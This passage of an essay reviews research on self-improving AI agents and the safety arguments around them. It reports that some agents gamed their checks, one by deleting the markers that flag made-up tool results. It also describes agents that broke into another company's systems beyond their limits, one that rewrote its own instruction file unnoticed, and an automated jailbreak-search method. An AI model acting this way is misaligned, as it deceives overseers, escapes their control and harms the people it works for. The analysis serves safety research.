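Some of the improvements also worked with other language models. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of a larger SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. With the same newer model, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only slightly higher than the first agent, 36.8 percent compared with 35.6 percent, so many of its changes may have suited only the model it evolved with.

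The agents chose what to improve next, so they had a little self-direction at level 2. People chose the benchmark and wrote the rules for selecting parents and keeping children, and the agents could not edit either. Later systems, including the group-evolving agents that pool experience across lineages, started from this design.

### Making the improver editable

The instructions a parent agent follows to find its next improvement are also fixed, and people wrote them for programming. This works as long as the task is also programming, because an agent that gets better at the task gets better at rewriting its own code. An agent that learned to write better poems would not get better at editing its code.

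*Hyperagents* addresses this by combining two agents in one program, one that does the task and one that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The researchers ran the system five times on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper on AI, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot.

Over 100 rounds, the median test score of the system with an editable improver rose from 0 to 0.710 on the paper task and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot task. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0 on both. It reached 0.590 and 0.348 after people adapted its instructions to each task, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The editable improver therefore did about as well as one that people had customized, without requiring that work.

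The starting score of 0 makes the gain on papers look larger than it was. The first agent failed because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use that format.

### Improving at improving

An agent that solves more tasks than its ancestors has improved at those tasks. It has improved at improving only if it also produces better successors than they did. The distinction matters for forecasts, because progress could speed up if each agent were better than the last at making the next one. *Hyperagents* measures this ability as follows:

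improvement = score of the best agent produced in 50 attempts − score of the starting agent

The researchers took rewriting agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad math problems. They froze the rewriting agents so that only the graders could change. The median improvement was 0.630, compared with 0 for the original rewriting agent. Transferring only the evolved rewriting agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the rewriting agent.

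The evolved rewriting agents had added a record of each version's scores and a memory for conclusions. In one entry, an agent noted that version 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. These additions would help with almost any task, which may be why they carried over.

This is the best evidence so far of a system getting better at making improvements, because the task was new and the experiment isolated the rewriting agent. But the graders started at 0 because of wrongly formatted answers, so the original rewriting agent may have failed at an early and fairly trivial step. The advantage also shrank in a longer comparison of 200 attempts, in which the rewriting agents could keep editing themselves. The experienced ones reached 0.640 and the fresh ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically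 significant.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used a tougher comparison. Their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites an agent that does AI research, such as training models and designing algorithms. Every version of the agent gets the same budget in dollars for each task, so no version can win by spending more. Each version's grade is its average score on data it never sees, and AIDE² keeps a new version only if it beats the best grade so far.

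In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which human engineers developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final evolved agent also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

One of the changes resembles what open-endedness researchers would have recommended. The first agent always refined its best solution. The final agent keeps solutions in several styles, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution in a different style. AIDE² found this change through a search that built only on the best agent so far.

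However, the human-built agent did all the rewriting in this run, so the run shows an agent getting better at research tasks but doesn't show whether it got better at producing successors. To test that, Srikanth and colleagues put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent, using three 50-step runs for each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got near its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but they consider the result inconclusive with so few runs.

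Together, the two studies suggest that evolved improvers can easily beat a deliberately simple improver but have not yet beaten a good one that people built. That would be enough to save a lot of engineering work, but it is not yet a sign of accelerating progress.

### Progress or drift

People set a fixed test in all these experiments. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at Cambridge, argues that this limits an agent because it "can only get as good as the test that scores it" (quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*). Once an agent has learned everything the test can measure, further improvements no longer raise its score.

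A system free to change its own standards risks drifting away from useful goals. In the early 1980s, the program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tried to avoid both problems by evolving the judges along with the agents. The name refers to the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The search runs in stages:

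1. Freeze one judge and use it to score the agents for the whole stage.
2. Meanwhile, evolve rival judges and test them on an anchor, which is a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the stage, replace the judge only if a rival does better on the anchor.
4. Delete every score that depended on the old judge, and start the next stage.

The comparison between judges uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible range. A judge right on 9 of 10 examples would get about 0.64, while one right on 85 of 100 would get about 0.78, so a judge can't win through a short lucky streak.

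On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the agent from the search with an evolving judge solved 82.1 percent of the held-out tasks. An agent from a similar search with a fixed test solved 75.0 percent, and the underlying model without an evolved agent solved 68.8 percent. On Polyglot the gap was smaller, at 71.7 to 69.9 percent. Both searches still counted the benchmark's own software tests, and the evolving judge added a review of the agents' code.

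Scientific papers have no such tests, so AI judges did all the scoring. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8 percent of the papers from the fixed-judge search and 38.8 percent of those from the Red Queen search, at about the same cost. Five times as much searching raised this only to 40.5 percent. One of the reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, but without it the best writer still leads by about 44 to 26 percent. The panel's average is hard to interpret, though, because one reviewer accepted 5 percent of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86 percent.

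The results on math proofs were mixed. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system, but it earned full marks less often (48.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.0 percent). When Iacob and colleagues left the grader out of their own search, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

These experiments show that a search can keep working when its test changes, and in programming the change helped. They don't show what would happen without an anchor, which Iacob and colleagues included because earlier research had documented drift in models trained on their own judgments.

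An anchor also limits what a system can change. Suppose a drug-discovery system that could replace its own test began to favor a quick chemical measurement that gives tidy scores but has little to do with killing parasites. An anchor of 200 compounds with known results in patients would expose the problem, because the new test would predict those results badly. But the same anchor would also reject a test that favored drugs clinics can store without refrigeration, because the anchor records only whether patients recovered. The system can find better ways to measure what people already want, but it can't adopt a different goal, so it doesn't reach level 3.

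People also had to correct the judges. A reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80 percent of human decisions. But this reward is appropriate only if all those papers deserved rejection, because a reviewer that correctly accepted a good one would lose points.

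Agents have interfered with fixed tests too. Zhang and colleagues ran a side experiment aimed at stopping agents from making up the results of tools they hadn't used, and one agent raised its score by removing the markers used to detect made-up results. AIDE²'s final agent also changed how a task was scored, but it did so by fixing a script that had failed every test case whenever one of them crashed. The two changes could look the same from the score alone, so telling them apart requires knowing what the test was for.

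Keeping part of a fixed test hidden may be a simpler safeguard. AIDE² selected agents on data they couldn't see, and Srikanth and colleagues then checked for cheating on a kind of task not used in the selection. The agents wrote code to speed up small pieces of a neural network, and the researchers checked whether the gains persisted in real training. The rate of reward hacking, meaning gains in the measured score without the intended benefit, fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent for the last, compared with 39 percent for Weco's human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the drop, so they can't say whether the hidden data was responsible.

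### Recursive's bet

Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up whose founders include Socher, Clune and Rocktäschel, plans to do this on a far larger scale. Four of its employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the company's investors. Recursive presents open-ended algorithms as the fastest path to superintelligence and cites biological and cultural evolution as precedents. "AI is code, and AI can code," Socher said in January, quoted in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). He hopes that closing this loop will automate the scientific method. In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) described a "Eureka machine" that would eventually produce almost all of humanity's future inventions. That month, the company signed a $410 million agreement with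 Amazon for computing infrastructure.

Recursive's system has so far worked on narrower problems. In June, the company's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported record results on three benchmarks, which measured language-model training on a fixed budget, the training speed of a small model, and the efficiency of code for graphics chips. The company says the system runs many lines of research at once toward "a target objective."

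In October, Recursive released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Recursive says AI helped with nearly every part of it, including the training data, the model's design and the code that runs it (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*). Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each piece of text. According to Recursive, the AI also made an unusual choice when compressing the final layer, whose numbers take up 4 bits each. A small team of people and agents finished the model in under four months.

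Flint is good evidence that automated research can produce a usable product, and the compression shows that such research can find options engineers usually avoid. Flint doesn't show how long the same team would have needed without the automated system. It is also weak evidence about open-endedness, since the system was given a definite goal, a coding model for laptops. To support the claim about the fastest path, Recursive would have to compare open-ended and directed research with equal budgets. The closest comparison so far is a much smaller experiment, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine scored about ten points higher than a version that always rewrote the best agent.

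The leading AI companies take a more directed approach, in which people pick a bottleneck and have a model work on it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 found a better way to run work in parallel, which sped up text generation by more than 20 percent (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's automated alignment researchers likewise worked on ten failures that people had already defined. Recursive's published results are much like these, since they also concern speed, cost and size. An open-ended approach would have a clearer advantage if the most valuable improvement were one that nobody had thought to measure, but Recursive has not yet published an example.

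## What proponents and critics say about safety

Open-endedness researchers warned early about the dangers of their own program. When Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, he described the aim as a runaway process that ends in intelligence superior to our own. He also discussed what could go wrong, although nobody was close to building such an algorithm.

Clune's first worry was that success might come without warning. Extra computing power will never turn a Go program into a general intelligence, but an AI-generating algorithm with the right parts might suddenly produce one when run on a large enough machine, and the scientist responsible might find out only afterwards. Clune thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected to see a lot of progress first.

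The resulting AI might also have bad values. A researcher who copied the ruthless competition of natural evolution could end up with violent or deceptive agents, because those traits had helped their ancestors win. Tierra had already produced a mild version of this when selection for copying led to parasites and cheats that Ray had not designed. Clune added that some people would use ruthless competition despite the danger if it were the fastest method, or if they merely thought it was.

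He also expected people to understand such an AI less well than one they had built piece by piece. But he conceded that ordinary neural networks were already so opaque that the difference might not matter. Finally, he said that simulated creatures might suffer, as animals did throughout the evolution of human intelligence. He called for safety research specific to AI-generating algorithms but didn't say what precautions would be enough.

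### Agents that outgrow their incentives

A year later, Ecoffet and colleagues, including Clune, proposed a research agenda. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The controlled society would probably progress slowly, but the free one might publish a better way to make a biological weapon. Ecoffet and colleagues see the same tension between creativity and control in open-ended search, and they don't know whether anyone can resolve it.

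Safety researchers in machine learning have mostly concentrated on control. In a standard cautionary tale, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the whole planet to do it. The story relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have any goal, however pointless. If the thesis is right, the machine could understand that its goal was trivial and pursue it anyway, so its designers would have to get the goal right in advance.

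Ecoffet and colleagues (2020) draw a different lesson from evolution. They argue that "nearly everything of moral worth" came from people outgrowing the incentive to survive and reproduce, so it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that produced them.

This argument is flawed because it relies on human standards, and humans are the agents that outgrew their incentives. Anyone who builds an AI is in evolution's position. If the goal of evolution had been to produce as many descendants as possible, birth control would have been a disaster. An AI that outgrew its incentives would be good for us only if it moved toward values we share. Ecoffet and colleagues recognize this and ask how likely evolution is to produce a morality like ours, and whether there are moral truths that any rational agent would discover. Neither question has a settled answer, so developers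 can't count on an AI moving toward our values.

People can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations by controlling which foxes reproduced. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, the toads failed to solve it and caused ecological havoc, and people could not recapture them.

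Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, but they suggest experiments that researchers could run on small systems:

- Stop a search partway, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. The further apart the copies end up, the less predictable the search is.
- Have a quality diversity search fill certain niches without ever finding a good solution for forbidden ones, or have novelty search collect robot behaviors without once crashing into a wall.
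- Use a learned model of human preferences to guide the search, since constant human supervision costs too much.
- Develop automatic ways to interpret neural networks whose design is unfamiliar.
- Move POET's walkers into a simulator with different physics, as a cheap substitute for testing them on real robots.

Avoiding forbidden niches may be the hardest of these, because the usual way to find out what a niche contains is to search it. A drug-discovery system, for example, would have to avoid new poisons without first designing any.

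### Risks at every link between people and AI

In their 2024 paper on superintelligence, Hughes and colleagues examine what could go wrong at each point where knowledge passes between people and AI.

| Link | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| AI creates something | Someone misuses it, or the system acts on it right away |
| People try to understand it | It is too complex for them to give informed oversight |
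| People try to guide the system | It has no clear objective to adjust, and it disappears into obscure theorems or useless proteins |
| Society adapts | Institutions react too slowly, or feedback loops cause something like a stock market flash crash |
| Everything works together | Parts that are safe separately interact badly |

Hughes and colleagues call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system that people would want to build. They consider understanding necessary for usefulness as well as safety, so they prefer designs that explain themselves. A well-designed system would also alert people to important surprises without being asked.

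Market pressure may not lead developers to provide the understanding that oversight requires, because buyers need some way to check a result but can often do without understanding it. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that a result can be useful before anyone fully understands it. Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any mathematician could explain all of it, and the proof was valuable anyway. A company could likewise sell an effective drug without knowing why it works.

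Hughes and colleagues accept that nobody will foresee every failure. They hope for "anti-fragile" safety, which gets stronger as people detect and respond to new problems. This can work when failures are small, visible and reversible. Schlak reports that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents went undiscovered for several days. Hugging Face could recover from that, but nobody can take back a recipe for a pathogen once it is published.

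### Why Clune went ahead

In May 2026, Clune published an essay explaining why he had co-founded Recursive despite the risks, which he says have cost him many nights' sleep. He gives three reasons:

1. The benefits are likely to outweigh the risks. He expects superintelligence to be able to cure all diseases, create abundance, and provide what people need without further damage to the planet.
2. Humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe.
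3. Open-ended methods can make AI safer by finding its flaws, which developers can then fix.

The first reason compares building superintelligence with never building it, but many critics would rather compare building it now with building it later, when people might understand it better. Delay would also mean that people die of diseases an earlier superintelligence might have cured. Weighing those deaths against the added safety requires an estimate of how much each year of delay reduces the risk, which the essay doesn't include.

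### Open-ended searches for flaws

The third reason has experiments behind it. Developers try to trick their chatbots into giving harmful answers so that they can fix the weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, automated this with a version of MAP-Elites. Their grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm, such as fraud, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. The program repeats four steps:

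1. Pick a prompt from the grid and a different cell to improve, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to suit the new cell's kind of harm and style of attack.
3. Send the rewritten prompt to the chatbot.
4. Have another model compare the chatbot's answer with its answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer gets the cell.

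After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the prompts in the grid worked against two small Llama chatbots that Meta had trained for safety, and 98 percent worked against two other small models. A version that did not build on earlier prompts did worse, so stepping stones helped here too.

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained a Llama chatbot on 1,200 such prompts, each paired with a refusal. On 300 prompts kept out of the training, the attacks' success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 percent, and the chatbot's scores on general tests barely changed. But when the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained chatbot, 39 percent of the resulting prompts worked.

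The higher figure is a better guide to safety. The 300 prompts came from searches against the old chatbot, so they resembled the training prompts, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the new one. Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of searching and training to lower the rate further.

Rainbow Teaming looks for known kinds of harm. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method meant to find abilities and failures that nobody had thought to test. One model invents tasks and writes the code that presents and scores them, and a second model attempts them. An archive keeps the tasks that are interestingly new. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 such tasks in 25 groups, for about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

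People judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores largely agreed with theirs (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), though less so on very difficult tasks. The automatic judge also tended to accept wrong answers, so the method can miss failures. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the tasks, the search found 2,873, including kinds that GPT-4o had not produced, so even a long list from one model is incomplete. Lu and colleagues recommend adding the method to existing safety tests rather than replacing them.

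Both methods support Clune's claim that open-ended search can help with safety. But they were tried only in single exchanges of text, on models that didn't change during the search, which is much easier than checking an agent that keeps rewriting itself. Neither method needs a self-improving AI, and any company can use them on its chatbots. Their success is therefore a good argument for this kind of testing but a weak one for building the self-improving AI that Recursive wants.

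### Whether self-improving AI is inevitable

Clune already held the second view in 2019, when he struggled to think of a powerful technology that people had not invented soon after it became possible. Exceptions are easy to overlook because a technology that people decide not to develop leaves no products behind. Human cloning may be an exception, since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 but have not cloned a person.

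Even if someone will eventually build self-improving AI, its timing and safeguards are not yet settled. A careful researcher who joins the effort may make the AI safer but may also make it arrive sooner, leaving everyone else less time to prepare. Clune told Schlak that he saw about a 10 percent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. If he is right, there is probably still time for decisions made now to affect the outcome.

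Much depends on what developers expect of one another. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we lack a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes, and analyzes the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two parties. An example with invented numbers shows how such a game can work. Two companies each decide whether to start or wait, and each rates its own outcome from 0 to 10.

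| The company's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 2 |
| Start, expecting to profit from being first | 8 | 3 |
| Start, fearing that it will lose control of its AI | 4 | 3 |

A company that expects to profit from being first does better by starting, whatever its rival does. If both companies think this way, both start and get 3, although each would have got 6 if both had waited. A company that fears losing control does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that its rival will also wait is more than one in three. Two such companies could wait indefinitely, but both will start if each becomes convinced that the other will. Telling companies that self-improving AI is inevitable can therefore make them more likely to start building it.

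AI developers are sending mixed signals about slowing down. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reported in September that several AI leaders had joined a call to slow down. Within days, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development, under human supervision. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". In November, the institute released a public statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Developers may not stop, but a call to slow down makes sense only if they can still choose the pace.

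### Safety checks that go out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers must deal with the risks of open-ended AI before deploying it on a large scale. They start from the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires an open-ended system to keep producing artifacts that are harder to predict. Someone who inspects the system today therefore can't foresee everything it will produce, and some of it may be dangerous.

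To state this formally, they define the risk of an artifact as the harm an inspector would expect from it, given what the inspector knows today. An artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is no higher than some limit, ε. A safety check fails to cover the future when

risk of an earlier artifact ≤ ε, but risk of a later artifact > ε

Suppose a regulator accepts at most one serious injury per 10,000 patients. A drug-discovery system's tenth compound has an expected rate of 0.5 per 10,000, so the regulator is right to approve it. Its 500th compound belongs to an unfamiliar chemical family and has an expected rate of 3 per 10,000, so it would have been wrong to approve in advance everything the system might make.

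The formula describes this kind of failure but doesn't prove that it will happen. Sheth and colleagues say the same of a similar formula for alignment, which they can't derive from novelty and learnability alone because it also depends on human values.

There is some evidence that such failures happen. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models became less safe after training on their own output, even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training did not fully restore their safety. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that modify themselves, criticizes this work for comparing agents before and after they evolved without showing that the evolution caused the failures. Sheth and colleagues also cite a report that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behavior. No one noticed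 the change for two weeks.

### What AlphaGo shows about the argument

An open-ended system can produce unpredictable artifacts without causing unpredictable harm if something limits what any of those artifacts can do. AlphaGo is open-ended under the definition that Sheth and colleagues adopt, and some of its moves astonished experts. But it could only place stones on a board, so even someone who couldn't predict a single move could have known from the start that none of them would hurt anyone.

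Sheth and colleagues also write that open-ended AI lacks the fixed reward that makes ordinary reinforcement learning easier to predict. But the definition of open-endedness they borrowed includes AlphaGo, which had such a reward. Their argument is much stronger for agents built on language models, which they say are their main concern.

Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle", in which no open-ended system can maximize safety, speed and novelty at once. But AlphaZero found new styles of chess within about a day, and nobody had to slow it down to keep it safe. The trade-off is real wherever safety testing takes time, as it does with drugs. Their example is OpenClaw, which gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its library of add-on skills. Ordinary software can also grow faster than its security improves, so this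 problem isn't specific to open-ended systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents behind the July break-in had assigned tasks, many of them accidentally impossible, when they acted outside their permitted limits. AlphaGo also had a fixed goal, so that goal was not what made it safe.

### Novelty, goals and access

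Comparing these cases with two others helps show where the danger comes from. An OpenClaw agent working on a user's email lost an earlier instruction to ask before acting and began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The agents on Cloos and colleagues' simulated island spent 30 hours doing whatever they chose.

| Case | Who set the goal | What the system could reach | Harm |
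|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Its designers | A Go board | None |
| Island agents | The agents | A simulated island | None |
| OpenClaw email agent | The user | A real inbox | Deleted messages |
| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, though the agents added shared aims | Another company's systems, after they got out of bounds | A break-in |

In these four cases, harm depended more on a system's access to the world than on who set its goal. AlphaGo and the island agents did many surprising things without hurting anyone. The email agent had an ordinary task and showed no inventiveness, but it still did damage. Four cases can't settle the question, and none combines fully self-chosen goals with wide access from the start.

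Novelty and self-set goals still matter because they make it harder to limit an agent's access. An inventive agent may find a way around those limits that its designers didn't think to block, and an agent with its own goals has more reasons to look for one.

A system built for scientific discovery can't really be confined to a closed world like AlphaGo's, because its results are useful only if they leave the computer. Even without a network connection, it could design a poison, and someone who read the design could make it. People therefore have to inspect the system's output as well as control what it can access.

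### What each view would require before deployment

| View | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Clune | Make safety a priority, increase the effort as AI becomes more powerful, and search automatically for flaws |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | Study control in low-stakes systems first, with no firm rule yet for deployment |
| Hughes and colleagues | Make sure that people can understand and guide the system, and be ready to respond quickly to new failures |
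| Sheth and colleagues | Test the oversight thoroughly, have outsiders help assess the risks, audit capable systems, and keep evaluating them after release |

Clune's requirements are the easiest to meet, because Recursive promises to expand its safety work "as needed" and would decide for itself when that is. Sheth and colleagues ask for more, but they don't say how capable a system must be to need an audit or what result should block its release. Weston and Foerster's co-improvement would avoid part of the problem by keeping people involved in the research, and Bengio's Scientist AI would do so by building a system without goals.

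In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which self-improvement arrangements need stronger safeguards. The four cases above suggest that the answer should depend on what a system can access, since "open-ended" describes both a Go program and an agent with unrestricted use of someone's computer.

The copied runs that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed could also supply some of the continuing checks that Sheth and colleagues want. Before letting a system operate for another month, a developer could start 100 copies from its current state and run each through a simulated month. If none of them crossed a safety limit, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the true violation rate was below about 3 percent. The permission would expire at the end of the month, and the developer would then repeat the test on the system in its new state. This assumes that the copies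 would behave in the simulation as they would outside it, a strong assumption for agents like OpenAI's, which put so much effort into working out how their test would score them.
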